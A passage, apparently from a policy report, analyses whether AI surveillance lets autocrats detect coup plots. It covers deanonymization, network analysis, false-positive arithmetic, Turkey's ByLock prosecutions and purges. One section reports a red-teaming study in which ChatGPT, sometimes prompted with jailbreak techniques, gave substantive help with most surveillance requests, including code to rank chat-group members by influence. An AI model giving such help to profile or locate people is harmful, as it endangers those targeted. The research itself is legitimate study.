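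Critics argued that this would not hold in much larger populations. In *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) found that four points singled out 98% of people in a dataset of one million. They estimated that the figure would still be 93% among 60 million, although they could prove a minimum of only 22%. People who rarely use their phones are harder to distinguish. According to *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research*, four points identified nearly 75% of frequent callers in Shenzhen, China, but only 37% of the city's mobile users were frequent callers.

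If an informer has seen the same unknown man at four secret meetings, and the man carried a phone, location records would probably show whose phone it was. The records alone would not show which meetings were secret, and most officers with unusual movements have a lawful reason for them.

A person's pattern of contacts can also identify them. Creţu, Monti and colleagues tested this on 43,606 mobile subscribers in *Interaction data are identifiable even across long periods of time* (2022). They gave a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, one week of a person's calls and texts and had it find the same person in earlier records under a different pseudonym. It was right 52% of the time when it also had the records of that person's contacts, and 15% of the time when it did not. When the two sets of records were 20 weeks apart, the 52% fell to 24%.

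Such a program could help a service find a known suspect who has changed his number, especially if investigators can check a shortlist. The right person was among the top 100 candidates 92% of the time. But the researchers always gave the program a specific person to find, and that person was always in the data.

### Criminal networks in phone data

Police have used network analysis on organised crime for years. *Detecting criminal organizations in mobile phone networks* (Ferrara, De Meo and colleagues, 2014) describes software that turns phone records into a network map. One case contained 543 phones and 1,229 links. An investigator can place a suspect at the centre of the map, see who is one or two steps away, and narrow the records to the hours around a crime. *Visualizing criminal networks reconstructed from mobile phone records* (2014) calls phone analysis a first step, after which investigators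 look at payments and personal relationships. Before a coup, investigators have no crime scene to give them a time and place, though a meeting reported by an informer might.

The software can also divide a network into groups without starting from a suspect. It searches for the division with the highest modularity, a measure that is high when people have many links inside their own group and few to other groups. Each group adds l/E − (d/2E)² to the total, where E is the number of links in the whole network, l is the number inside the group, and d is the sum of its members' links. The first term is the share of all links that fall inside the group, and the second is the share expected by chance.

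This method tends to miss small groups in large networks, as Ferrara and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose that five plotters all phone one another and that a single further link connects them to a battalion. The plotters' d is 21, because each has four links to the others and one also has the link to the battalion. From the formula, merging two groups joined by one link raises the total whenever the product of their d values is less than 2E. In a network with a million links, the software would therefore merge the plotters with the battalion if the battalion's d were below about 95,000. A battalion of 800 soldiers with 50 links each has a d of 40,000, so the software would put the plotters and the battalion in one group.

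Ferrara and colleagues let detectives correct the groups by hand, which helps if the detectives already know something about the people involved.

### Language models that put names to accounts

Older software needed neat tables of calls, locations or ratings, but language models can work with ordinary writing. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) showed that language models could use such writing to identify the people behind anonymous accounts. They removed names and other direct identifiers, then tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles with accounts on the technology forum Hacker News, choosing from about 89,000 accounts.

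The system worked in four steps:

1. A language model summarised what each person had revealed, such as jobs, cities and interests.
2. A search program compared these summaries and produced a shortlist of 100 accounts for each profile.
3. Language models chose the likeliest account and checked whether it fitted.
4. The system gave each match a confidence score and made no guess when the score was too low.

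The system found 45.1% of the accounts when its threshold was set so that 99% of its guesses were correct, compared with 0.1% for an older statistical method. In a separate test, an AI agent that could search the web identified 226 of 338 Hacker News users from edited summaries of their posts, at a cost of $1 to $4 each. It named the wrong person 25 times.

An officer who has complained about his government under a pseudonym for years should therefore assume that a service could identify him. But Lermen and colleagues caution that their results may overstate how well the method would work in practice. They could check their answers only because the people they studied had publicly linked their accounts, and people who want to stay anonymous may reveal less.

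People who write more are also easier to find. In a test on film discussions, the system found 48.1% of users who mentioned ten or more of the same films in two sets of posts, but only 3.1% of those with one film in common.

One result seems especially relevant to plots because it concerns very rare matches. Lermen and colleagues calculated that if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their method would find at least 9% of the matches and 90% of its guesses would be correct. To achieve this, the method could wrongly match only about one in a million of the accounts that had no match. They tested about 5,000 such accounts, too few to measure an error rate that low. Even if the method made no mistakes on those 5,000, its true error rate could be as high as six in 10,000, and then only about 1.5% of its guesses would be correct.

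Even when a match is correct, the service learns only who wrote the text. Many officers complain anonymously but never plot, and a careful plotter may write nothing in public.

### Insider threats and unusual payments

Companies face a problem similar to a security service's when an employee plans to steal data or sabotage a system, because the employee, like a plotting officer, has legitimate access. Detection software usually learns how each person normally uses computers and flags departures from that pattern.

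Real cases are scarce and employers rarely publish them, so researchers often use artificial records created by the CERT Division at Carnegie Mellon University. One version simulates 4,000 employees, five of whom are malicious. Tuor and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Unsupervised Insider Threat Detection*, tested neural networks on it. Their best model ranked malicious events, on average, as more unusual than about 95.5% of all events. That would save analysts a lot of work, but a service that investigated the most unusual 4.5% of 4,000 officers would still have 180 people to look at. The simulated culprits also followed their designers' scripts, and real plotters may be less conspicuous.

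Anomaly detection can also flag innocent officers and miss coup plotters. Officers' routines change for ordinary reasons, such as a promotion, a new posting, a divorce or a military exercise, while plotters who sound out a colleague over dinner may not change their routines at all.

Banks have more examples of financial crime to learn from, and such examples can improve detection. In *Machine learning methods to detect money laundering in the Bitcoin blockchain*, Lorenz and colleagues (2020) found that software that only looked for unusual transactions did poorly at finding illicit ones. Software that learned from known cases did much better, even when the researchers labelled only 5% of the transactions.

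No bank has a comparable collection of payments made for coups. Software trained on money laundering might have flagged the company account in the Nigerian case if the payments followed a familiar pattern. But the alert would have been for suspected fraud or corruption, and someone would still have had to connect the company with the officers.

### Using a chatbot to build surveillance tools

Building surveillance software takes programmers, and a general-purpose chatbot can now do some of their work. Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant*, put 110 surveillance-related requests to the public version of ChatGPT between March and May 2026 and reviewed every answer by hand. Half the requests were plain, and the rest used techniques meant to get around ChatGPT's safeguards. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 plain requests and with 73 of all 110.

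It helped with six of the seven plain requests about cameras, sensors and similar equipment, but with only two of the seven about automated systems that would plan and carry out surveillance largely by themselves. In response to one plain request, it wrote a program to record the messages in a chat group, map the members' connections, and rank the ten most influential members by eigenvector centrality, one of the measures Healy had used on Revere.

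Hussain judged whether the answers were substantive, not whether the resulting systems would catch anyone. Some of the requests could also have ordinary uses, such as recognising faces across several cameras. Hussain chose the requests to explore the range of help available, so the percentages do not show how often ChatGPT would help a typical user. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, did not disclose which version answered, and later models may behave differently.

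A large security service gains little from a chatbot that explains standard methods because it already has engineers. A small or poor service might gain more, and so might plotters, who need to know where ministers live and which officers guard them. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 12 of the 17 requests about profiling, locating or identifying individuals.

### Searching with and without a suspect

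A service that has no suspect must search everyone's records for a pattern that distinguishes plotters from other officers, and it has few examples to learn from. The Cline Center's 281 conspiracies come from many countries and several decades, and some predate mobile phones. To train software, a service would also need communications from plotters before their arrest and from similar officers who were not plotting. *Machine Learning Against Terrorism* argues that machine learning has inherent performance limits when governments use it for mass surveillance. The shortage of examples is worse for coups than for terrorism, because there are fewer cases and armies differ so much.

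Training on old cases could also mislead the software. If AI lets five people do what used to take twenty, a program trained on plots of twenty would look for messengers and planners that the smaller group no longer needs.

Some of the evidence, like the notebook in the Nigerian case, never enters the records. Ferrara and colleagues cite earlier work that describes data on criminal networks as inevitably incomplete, with uncertain boundaries. *Hiding individuals and communities in a social network* (Waniek and colleagues, 2018) found that people can also lower their apparent importance in a network without losing much influence. A low importance score is therefore weak evidence that someone is unimportant, particularly if he knows that a security service is calculating it.

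Having one reliable suspect makes these problems much smaller. Investigators can ask who met him on particular dates, so they no longer need software that recognises plotters in general. They can also fill gaps by searching his home and questioning his contacts. The duty desk and the regimental doctor will still appear on the list, but people can check a few dozen names. The best results from phone, location and contact records all come from searches that start with a known person or a few known facts.

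This could matter most for plots whose members know only one or two of the others. An informer in such a plot can betray few people directly, but phone and location records may lead investigators from those few to the rest. Good software would then turn a partial leak into full exposure, and h in the exposure formula would rise even though no member had become more likely to talk.

Language models might eventually let security services search for plots without starting from a suspect, by reading what officers write instead of counting whom they contact. None of these experiments tested whether a model could find a plot in an army's private messages. A model would probably catch plotters who discussed their plans openly. But investigators in Nigeria say the suspects there used code words, which a model would have had to notice among the jokes, nicknames and military jargon of thousands of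 loyal soldiers.

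## False alarms and mass purges: the arithmetic and the court records

A search that starts without a suspect has to examine thousands of loyal officers to find a few plotters, so even a low error rate produces many false alarms. Suppose ten of an army's 50,000 officers are plotting, and the security service's software flags 99% of plotters and wrongly flags 1% of loyal officers. It will flag about ten plotters and 500 loyal officers, so only about 2% of the officers it flags are guilty.

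### Why most of the list is innocent

If b is the base rate, s the share of plotters the software flags, and f the share of loyal officers it flags by mistake, the guilty share of the list is sb / [sb + f(1 − b)]. Here b is 0.02%, and raising s hardly helps because there are only ten plotters to find. Cutting f from 1% to 0.1% leaves 50 loyal officers on the list instead of 500 and raises the guilty share to about 17%. For half the list to be guilty, f has to fall to roughly the base rate, or one mistake per 5,000 loyal officers.

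A second test can also shorten the list. If the first test uses phone records, the service might run a second on the flagged officers' bank records, with the same error rates. If the two tests' errors are unrelated, only five loyal officers fail both, and about 66% of the officers still on the list are guilty.

| Method | Plotters flagged | Loyal officers flagged | Guilty share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
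| One test, f = 1% | 9.9 | 500 | 2% |
| One test, f = 0.1% | 9.9 | 50 | 17% |
| Two tests, unrelated mistakes | 9.8 | 5 | 66% |
| Two tests, half the mistakes shared | 9.8 | 252 | 4% |
| Two tests, all results the same | 9.9 | 500 | 2% |

It is hard to find data sources whose mistakes are unrelated. An officer who is having an affair may make secretive calls, visit hotels and withdraw cash, so his phone, location and bank records will all look suspicious for the same innocent reason.

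Detection software usually gives each person a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the service acts. Suppose the scores of loyal officers and plotters follow two bell curves of equal width. The averages are 4.65 standard deviations apart in a strong system, which produces the 99% and 1% used above, and three standard deviations apart in a weak one.

| Loyal officers flagged | Plotters caught by strong system | Plotters caught by weak system |
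| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 9.9 | 7.5 |
| 50 | 9.4 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 8.2 | 2.4 |

A stricter threshold spares loyal officers and misses more plotters under both systems, but the strong system loses far fewer.

### The calibration dilemma

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call the choice of threshold "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". They argue as follows:

1. A system that predicts who is dangerous deals in probabilities, so a regime has to set a threshold.
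2. A low threshold sweeps up innocent people, and a high one misses real opponents.
3. Both mistakes are costly. Wrongful punishment causes anger and swamps the security services with false leads, while missed opponents are free to organise.
4. Real threats are rare, so even an accurate system flags mostly innocent people.
5. People change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for, so its lessons from old data go out of date.
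6. Officials and suppliers distort the data. Local officials hide trouble or exaggerate it, depending on what their superiors want to hear, and companies overstate how reliable their products are.

They conclude that better AI can move the trade-off but not remove it, and that regimes will swing between harshness and leniency.

The first two premises hold for any imperfect system, but they do not establish how much the trade-off matters. Better software can lower the error rate, though it cannot change the base rate, so Anastasopoulos and Lian are only partly right that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events. A ruler whose system caught eight of ten plotters and flagged five loyal officers would still face a trade-off, but not much of a dilemma.

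The records limit how accurate any program can be. If some plotters leave no unusual traces, no program can flag them without also flagging loyal officers whose records look the same. More computing power would not help, although new sources of data might. The fifth premise matters here because plotters who know what a service collects can try to leave fewer traces.

The evidence for a political backlash comes mainly from China's pandemic controls. An app gave each citizen a green, yellow or red code, and a red code could confine a healthy person to his home. Protests spread in November 2022, and the government abruptly lifted most restrictions in December. But the protesters were also angry about the lockdowns, which would have been unpopular even if every code had been accurate. In Henan province, officials reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them from protesting, which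 was deliberate abuse rather than a prediction error. Neither episode shows how officers would react if software wrongly flagged some of them as plotters.

A flag also doesn't have to lead to an arrest, because a person can check it first. Anastasopoulos and Lian reply that human checks create a bottleneck, which is a serious problem when a system scans a whole country. The problem is smaller for an officer corps. If a discreet check took three working days, about seven investigators could check all 510 flagged officers in a year. But the plotters might strike before then, and a system that produced a new list every month would need many more investigators.

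### Narrowing the field first

Investigators can raise the base rate before they use any software by narrowing the pool of suspects. Suppose 500 officers command units near the capital, and six of the ten plotters are among them. The original test, with its 1% false positive rate, would flag about six plotters and five loyal officers, so more than half of those flagged would be guilty. If an informer then named a garrison of 200 officers that contained five plotters, the test would flag about five plotters and two loyal officers, and 72% of those flagged would be guilty.

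Anastasopoulos and Lian largely accept this, since they consider AI far more reliable when the state already has a suspect. Narrowing the search also introduces errors, because the search near the capital misses four plotters and the informer may be lying. If such informers are right only half the time, the guilty share in the garrison example falls from 72% to 56% on average.

Those missed plotters may matter less than the dilemma implies, because catching one plotter can lead investigators to the others. With the weak system and the strictest threshold, each plotter has only a 24% chance of being on the list. But if these chances are independent, there is a 93% chance that the list includes at least one of the ten, alongside about five loyal officers. A ruler could therefore use a very strict threshold to limit harm to innocent people and still have a good chance of uncovering the plot.

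This works less well against small plots. With five plotters the 93% falls to 74%, and with one it is 24%. If AI allows plots to shrink, a service will have to loosen its threshold and flag more loyal officers to keep the same chance of finding one. The chances of catching each plotter may also not be independent, since plotters who all avoid their phones may all escape notice.

### ByLock in Turkey

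Turkey's response to the 2016 coup attempt shows on a huge scale what happens when a state treats a digital trace as proof of disloyalty. On the night of 15 July, plotters who controlled more than 8,000 military personnel bombed parliament and attacked the president's hotel, and more than 250 people died. The government blamed followers of Fethullah Gülen, a Turkish cleric in Pennsylvania, whose movement it classed as an armed terrorist organisation. Gülen denied ordering the coup.

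The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023) describes how ByLock, an encrypted messaging app, became the main evidence against many of the accused. Turkey's intelligence agency, MİT, got into the app's server in Lithuania in early 2016, believing that only members of the movement used the app. By May it was sharing the data with the police and other bodies, but the coup attempt still took place two months later.

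The server held 215,092 registrations, but the app did not ask for real names. Investigators therefore searched Turkish internet companies' records for connections to the server's nine internet addresses and matched those connections to phone and broadband subscribers. Matching the two sets of records required no AI. By March 2017 MİT had a list of 129,862 users.

Turkish courts held that proof of using ByLock was enough to convict someone of membership of an armed terrorist organisation, whatever the messages said and whoever received them. They reasoned that the movement had developed the app for its members alone, so anyone who used it must have been a member who accepted the movement's hierarchy and shared its aims. Experts for the defence replied that anyone could download ByLock from an app store and that other apps also offered encryption and self-deleting messages.

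A court sentenced Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a schoolteacher in Kayseri, to six years and three months in prison. The courts relied on reports that he had connected to ByLock in October 2015, nine months before the coup attempt. He denied ever using it. The other evidence was his account at a bank linked to the movement and his membership of a trade union and a teachers' association, all legal at the time.

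### The 11,480 people wrongly linked to the app

In December 2017 the Ankara prosecutor's office announced that software known as Mor Beyin ("Purple Brain") had redirected 11,480 phone numbers to ByLock's server without their users' knowledge. DW reported that nearly 1,000 of these users were in jail. Hürriyet Daily News' *Ankara prosecutor demands release of 1,000 FETÖ suspects after Bylock investigation* quotes the chief prosecutor saying he would seek their release if there was no other evidence against them. One prisoner, the newspaper accountant Emre İper, had spent 266 days in jail, according to Bianet.

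The number equals about 9% of the March 2017 list. Investigators had checked that list against a further set of internet traffic records. The check did not expose the error because those records contained it too, presumably since the redirected phones really had connected to the server. Experts commissioned by the authorities said in 2020 that closer analysis could distinguish redirected connections from ordinary ones.

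The 9% also leaves out any undiscovered mistakes. Prosecutors accused Taner Kılıç, the chair of Amnesty International's Turkish section, of using ByLock. Amnesty's *The Taner Kılıç Prosecution* (2017) reports that two independent forensic examinations it commissioned found no sign that the app had ever been on his phone.

Even a perfect list of ByLock users would have been a very poor list of coup plotters. About 118,000 names remained after the correction. If 8,000 of these people had been soldiers in the coup attempt, which is surely far too many, they would have made up only 7% of the list. The list was also an incomplete guide to the movement. According to a Turkish police report, 5,922 of the 8,723 people charged with belonging to the movement's secret network inside the police, or about two-thirds, were ByLock users. Even that share may overstate how well the list identified members,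 since some of the accused may have been charged because they were on it.

### The judgment and what followed

On 26 September 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Turkey had violated Yalçınkaya's rights to a fair trial and to freedom of association, and the principle that nobody may be punished for something that was not a crime in law. The judges accepted that using ByLock could suggest some connection with the Gülen movement. But the crime also required knowledge of the movement's violent aims and an intention to further them. The Turkish courts had inferred both from the use of the app, which created "an almost automatic presumption of guilt". They had also failed to explain why the defence could not have the raw data, which made the evidence very hard to challenge.

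The main fault was therefore that the courts convicted people without examining what each of them knew or intended. They would still have done so if software had identified every ByLock user correctly. Judges could make the same mistake with a score from a more advanced system if they treated it as a verdict.

The court called the problem systemic and told Turkey to address it beyond this one case, since more than 8,000 similar applications were already pending. Euronews (2023) reported that Turkey's justice minister called the ruling "unacceptable" and said the court should not have re-examined evidence that Turkish judges had found sufficient.

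Since then, the European Court of Human Rights has found violations in batches. Its *Judgment concerning Türkiye* covered 239 applications in July 2025, and Völkerrechtsblog's *From Evidence to Assumption* (2026) counts 2,420 applicants in three judgments that December. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *ECtHR faults Turkey in 893 more cases over systemic flaws* reports the next batch, in June 2026. Haberler's *Yeneroğlu, AİHM'in ByLock kararlarında 947 başvurucuya ihlal tespitini değerlendirdi* (2026) reports judgments for 947 more applicants in September, after which an independent MP called for a law to allow retrials.

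The court also extended its reasoning beyond the app. ECBA's *Grand Chamber Finds Violation of Article 7 in Yasak v. Türkiye* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the court ruled for Şaban Yasak by 11 votes to six, reversing a 2024 decision. It found that Turkish courts had not shown how his earlier, lawful work in the movement's educational network proved that he knew of any terrorist aims. The ruling is relevant to network analysis in general, because a map of contacts can show that someone belongs to a group but not what he knows about its leaders' plans.

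Turkey's Constitutional Court has been inconsistent. According to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey’s Constitutional Court faults Gülen-linked conviction based mainly on ByLock app use*, the court found in February 2026 that another teacher, Ramazan Çakır, had not had a fair trial, because the lower court did not assess whether he had used ByLock to communicate within the organisation. In July, ten years after the coup attempt, it rejected a complaint from a convicted ByLock user with 1,071 recorded connections, as reported in SON TV's *AYM’den ByLock kararı* (2026).

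### Why a ruler may punish people he knows are innocent

Some rulers mind false positives very little, although the calibration dilemma assumes that false positives hurt the ruler. In *Rational Dictators and the Killing of Innocents* (2011), Paul Gregory, Philipp Schröder and Konstantin Sonin used Soviet archives to argue that Stalin's mass killings could be rational from his point of view. A dictator who fears his enemies but cannot identify them may knowingly kill many innocent people so that fewer enemies survive.

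If a ruler loses L by sparing a plotter and C by punishing a loyal officer, he gains by punishing anyone whose probability of guilt is higher than C/(C + L). If L is 1,000 times C, this threshold is about 0.1%, and he would punish all 510 officers on the original list although he knew that 98% of them were innocent. If L were only 20 times C, the threshold would be nearly 5%, and he would want better evidence first.

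Stalin's secret police went further and set quotas before choosing most of the victims. Order No. 00447, issued in July 1937, gave each region a number of people to shoot or send to camps. Local officials then asked for higher quotas, which supports Anastasopoulos and Lian's sixth premise. An AI system that ranked the population by suspicion would have given these officials names without reducing the quotas.

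More accurate software could still spare innocent people, even under a ruthless ruler. If the ruler with the 1,000-to-one ratio sets the threshold that suits him best, he punishes about 1,040 loyal officers with the weak system and about 190 with the strong one. The number falls because the strong system lets him better tell who is dangerous. But cheap software might tempt him to screen people he would otherwise have left alone.

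### When purges remove threats and when they create them

A purge is most likely to remove a threat when the ruler knows who the plotters are and they are too weak to strike first. A failed coup often creates both conditions, since soldiers who seized a bridge, for example, have revealed who they are and been defeated. After July 2016, according to Ülgül and Demir, Turkey dismissed around 20,000 officers, soldiers and cadets and arrested another 4,000 officers. About 150 generals and admirals lost their posts or went to prison. Turkey has had no coup attempt since.

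The purge may not be the whole explanation, because the government also moved the gendarmerie and coast guard under the interior ministry, took control of promotions, and gave the police heavier weapons. The purge also punished people who posed no military threat. One decree in September 2016 dismissed 50,875 civil servants, more than half of them from the education ministry.

Purges fail when rulers look for plotters in the wrong place. Adnan Menderes, who became Turkey's prime minister in 1950, replaced the chief of the general staff, three of the four force commanders, and other generals he distrusted. He paid less attention to lower-ranking officers, who resented their low pay, his contempt for the commanders, and his use of troops against demonstrators. On 27 May 1960, mid-level officers overthrew him. The new rulers, afraid of a countercoup, then dismissed almost all the generals and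 thousands of other officers, but further coup attempts followed in 1962 and 1963.

Software trained only on past cases of disloyal generals might have repeated Menderes's mistake, by rating generals as dangerous and overlooking majors.

Purges can also turn loyal officers into plotters if loyalty no longer protects them. In an earlier example from the formal models, the risk of exposure deters a general from rebelling until his chance of wrongful removal exceeds about 13%. With a 1% error rate per screening, his cumulative risk would pass 13% after 14 years if the service screened him every year, acted on every flag without further inquiry, and made unrelated mistakes each time. With monthly screening it would take 14 months. In practice an officer cleared once will often be cleared again, but he can't be sure of that when he sees colleagues disappear.

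The officers who remain after a purge matter more than their dismissed friends, however furious those friends may be, because they still command troops. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that surveillance deters people partly because they believe it detects everything, and that visible mistakes weaken this belief. Wrongful arrests could therefore make the remaining officers more resentful and less afraid of detection, though frightened officers may also become too suspicious of one another to conspire.

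A purge may also weaken the army. Ülgül and Demir note that choosing officers for loyalty instead of merit can make armed forces less effective. Stalin's purge of the Red Army in 1937 and 1938 killed three of its five marshals and removed many experienced commanders. The army then fought badly against Finland in the winter of 1939–40, although historians disagree about how much the purge was to blame.

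### China's military purges

Xi Jinping has removed many of China's most senior officers since 2023. They include the defence minister Li Shangfu and He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces. In January 2026 the authorities announced that they were investigating Zhang Youxia, the commission's other vice-chairman. Official statements have mostly alleged corruption and breaches of party discipline, but the military's newspaper also accused Zhang of undermining Xi's authority over the army.

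There is no good public evidence that the authorities used data analysis to choose the targets. They have described the alleged offences but not how they found them. The clearest public clue, which points to informers, is a July 2023 appeal by the military's equipment department for tips about corrupt purchases going back to 2017. Investigators may well have used software to examine contracts and bank accounts, but that would be a search for corruption, which is far more common than coup plotting and leaves more records. China also hasn't published evidence that would let outsiders judge whether any of the officers were disloyal, so they cannot use these cases to estimate how often such searches are right.

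## Observed AI surveillance in autocracies and its effect on elites

The Chinese authorities reveal little about how they investigate generals, but the finance ministry keeps a database of government contracts, including those for software that local police buy to watch the public. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) used this database to test whether facial recognition reduces unrest.

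### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Beraja and colleagues identified 28,023 contracts under which police and other public security bodies bought from facial-recognition firms. One, signed in Heilongjiang province in 2018, called for a system covering at least 30 million people. The researchers also used news coverage to identify 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They compared purchases and unrest across 344 prefectures, the administrative level below the province.

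Police buy more AI after unrest, so simply comparing places with more and less of it would be misleading. The researchers therefore used the weather, which police can't control. On days when people are protesting elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder affect whether a prefecture has unrest too. The researchers tested whether weather that favours unrest had a smaller effect in prefectures where police had already bought more AI.

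Weather favourable to unrest had less effect in prefectures with more AI. In a prefecture with an average stock of AI, weather one standard deviation more favourable to unrest raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. Where the stock of AI was one standard deviation above average, the rise was about 0.69, a quarter less. A similar increase in the combined stock of AI and high-resolution cameras cut the weather's effect by at least half. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools.

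These results apply to surges in unrest. In average weather, a larger stock of AI made almost no difference, so the results don't show that facial recognition cut Chinese unrest overall by a quarter. The main estimate is also imprecise, and in some versions it is statistically significant only at the 10% level. Police who bought more AI may also have differed in other ways, such as having better informers. AI bought by other public bodies had no effect, however, which makes a general difference in local government a less likely explanation.

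Recorded dissent in China has kept rising, as Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*. Dissent might have risen faster without AI, so this doesn't contradict Beraja and colleagues. But it suggests that surveillance has not removed people's reasons to protest, such as unpaid wages and seized land.

Buying AI also led local police forces to hire fewer people a year later, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks. Foreign Affairs' *The Digital Dictators* (2020) contrasts automated monitoring with East Germany's Stasi, which had almost 100,000 regular employees and, by some accounts, at least 500,000 informants. Savings on this scale matter less for detecting coup plots. Labour costs were never the main obstacle to watching officers, because even a poor government can afford an informer in every battalion.

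### Digital repression and protest in other dictatorships

*Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) covers dictatorships around the world from 2001 to 2017. It combines experts' ratings of six practices into one index: censoring, monitoring and shutting down social media; filtering and shutting down the internet; and creating state-controlled alternatives to social media.

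When a regime's score rose by one unit, slightly more than a standard deviation, the chance of at least one protest in the following year fell by 4 to 6 percentage points. The average chance was 58%, so the effect was modest. The number of protests fell by about 6% to 10%.

The evidence on regime survival is weaker. Regimes with higher digital repression scores were less likely to collapse. Each additional unit was associated with an annual risk about 1.3 percentage points lower, compared with an average risk of 3.7%. But regimes that increased their own digital repression did not become safer, which suggests that the more repressive regimes may have been more stable for other reasons. The difference between regimes was also not statistically significant under two other standard methods.

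Only one of the six practices, monitoring social media, is a form of surveillance. The six tend to occur together, so the study cannot separate their effects. Shutting down the internet may stop a crowd from gathering, but officers in the same barracks can still meet in person.

### Why fewer protests need not mean fewer coups

Frantz and colleagues had good reason to concentrate on protest, because protests ended 23% of the dictatorships that fell between 2001 and 2017, while coups ended only 9%. Coups had ended about a third of the 198 that fell between 1946 and 2000. The researchers' later sample has 41 collapses, so coups probably caused about four of them, which is too few to show whether digital repression prevents coups.

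These figures also track regimes rather than individual rulers, so they don't count it as a collapse when generals replace a dictator but keep his system. Yoo and Moon (2025) argue in *Digital Repression Beyond the Masses* that research on digital repression has neglected elites even though insiders have removed most authoritarian leaders.

Protesters and plotters also leave different traces. Talgatova (2026) writes in *Information Control in Autocracies* that a ruler who fears protest needs to know what the public resents, while one who fears his colleagues needs credible information about their intentions. Facial recognition can identify a stranger in a crowd, but the security services already know who the generals are, and footage of two of them entering army headquarters doesn't reveal what they intend.

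Suppressing protest may still prevent some coups indirectly. According to allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?*, a mass uprising in Madagascar in October 2025 led an elite army unit, CAPSAT, to remove the president and install Colonel Michael Randrianirina. If surveillance had kept the protests small, the soldiers might not have had the opportunity or the excuse to seize power.

Officers also watch how a ruler handles unrest. Inkstick's *Archetypes of Autocracy* describes research by Davenport and colleagues on Africa and Latin America from 1990 to 2006. The research found that rulers were more vulnerable to coups when their repression looked weaker than people expected given the challenge, and to revolution when it looked far harsher than expected. Surveillance that stops a protest early could therefore spare a ruler a public test of his strength.

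### Smaller ruling coalitions and quieter elites

Martínez Pérez (2026), in *When Algorithms Replace Parties*, studies elites more directly. He tracks how each of 65 authoritarian regimes in Africa, Asia, the Middle East and the former Soviet Union changed from 2000 to 2023, allowing for worldwide trends. Regimes that adopted AI surveillance tended to have smaller ruling coalitions, more united elites and more personal rule. Their ruling parties also tended to become stronger locally, and opposition parties tended to hold fewer seats in parliament.

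His explanation is that rulers once relied on parties and parliaments to learn who was disloyal, and AI gives them another way to find out. Members of the elite know they are more visible and might be labelled plotters, so they hide their opinions and talk less to one another. This makes it harder for them to bargain as a group, so the ruler can share power with fewer of them.

If this is right, AI could prevent plots without detecting any, because a plot begins with a conversation. But the study does not measure coups or plots, and causation may run the other way. A ruler who is already pushing out his colleagues has reason to buy surveillance, and comparing the same regime at different times cannot rule this out.

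The finding about united elites is also ambiguous, because people who hide their opinions look united. A regime might therefore appear most cohesive when its members are most afraid. *Surveillance Silences the Informed*, a survey experiment in Kazakhstan, found that surveillance silenced better-informed people the most. The participants were ordinary citizens, but if officials react similarly, a ruler will hear less from the people who know most about what is going wrong.

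Surveillance may also tempt rulers to spend less on buying support. Research by Xu Xu, cited in *How Authoritarianism Transforms* (Schlumberger, Edel and colleagues, 2023), found that digital surveillance makes repression more targeted, which reduces how much a dictator needs to spend this way. Officers who lose money or influence as a result have more reason to plot.

The earlier model of a general choosing between loyalty and rebellion can illustrate this. In that example, his position was worth 0.4 to him, and he stayed loyal if the chance of detection was above about 34%. If the ruler cuts the position's value to 0.3, the chance of detection has to exceed 47%. The general would then rebel even if a surveillance system raised that chance from 20% to 40%, which would have been enough to keep him loyal before the cut.

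### What services have bought and how they have used it

Martínez Pérez measures AI surveillance with an index from a book by Feldstein (2021), a researcher on digital repression at the Carnegie Endowment. Sources on the spread of this technology often concern sales. An earlier Feldstein report, which Beraja and colleagues used to trace Chinese exports, lists about 1,300 items from 75 countries, including a Huawei case study about a "safe city" project in Laos. A supplier's case study is good evidence that a system was sold, but it does little to show that the system works or that officials use it against their colleagues.

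Most evidence of AI surveillance in autocracies concerns its use on the general public rather than on elites. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) traces how six governments developed and deployed AI systems, including China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which police use in Xinjiang, and Sfera, the facial-recognition system in Moscow's metro. In Xinjiang, the authorities have combined biometric data, phone tracking and AI risk scores to monitor the Uyghur population.

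Other surveillance tools could be used on officers. According to Schlumberger and colleagues, Russia's SORM-3 programme uses probes on the country's internet cables to store traffic on government servers. Officers' messages travel over the same cables, so a security service could search the stored traffic for them, although encryption would hide much of the content. Egypt's government installed software on dissidents' phones that could read files and emails and show whom they had contacted. Frantz and colleagues cite reports that at least 33 opposition figures were arrested as a result. The same software would work on an officer's phone, but someone would first have to select that officer as a target.

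Research that Frantz and colleagues cite found that Chinese censors often leave up complaints about local corruption on Weibo, a social media site, so that the leadership can see how local officials behave. This method relies on complaints from victims, so it would not expose a discreet plotter, who has no victims until he acts.

A contract proves that a service bought a system, and arrests such as those in Egypt can prove that it used one. Showing that AI can detect coup plots would require a case in which software led investigators to a plotter nobody had reported. Even such a case would not resolve Anastasopoulos and Lian's calibration dilemma, because the same software might have flagged many loyal officers.

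### The coups since 2020

The Institute for Security Studies' *Tackling democratic subversions is the pathway to preventing coups in Africa* lists eleven successful military coups in nine African countries between 2020 and 2025. Coups should instead have become rarer as AI surveillance spread if it strongly protected incumbents.

| Coup | Who led it |
| --- | --- |
| Mali, 2020 | Five army colonels |
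| Mali, 2021 | Colonel Goïta, one of the five and by then interim vice-president |
| Chad, 2021 | The late president's son, who commanded the presidential guard |
| Guinea, 2021 | The head of the army's special forces |
| Sudan, 2021 | General Burhan, the army chief, who already shared power |
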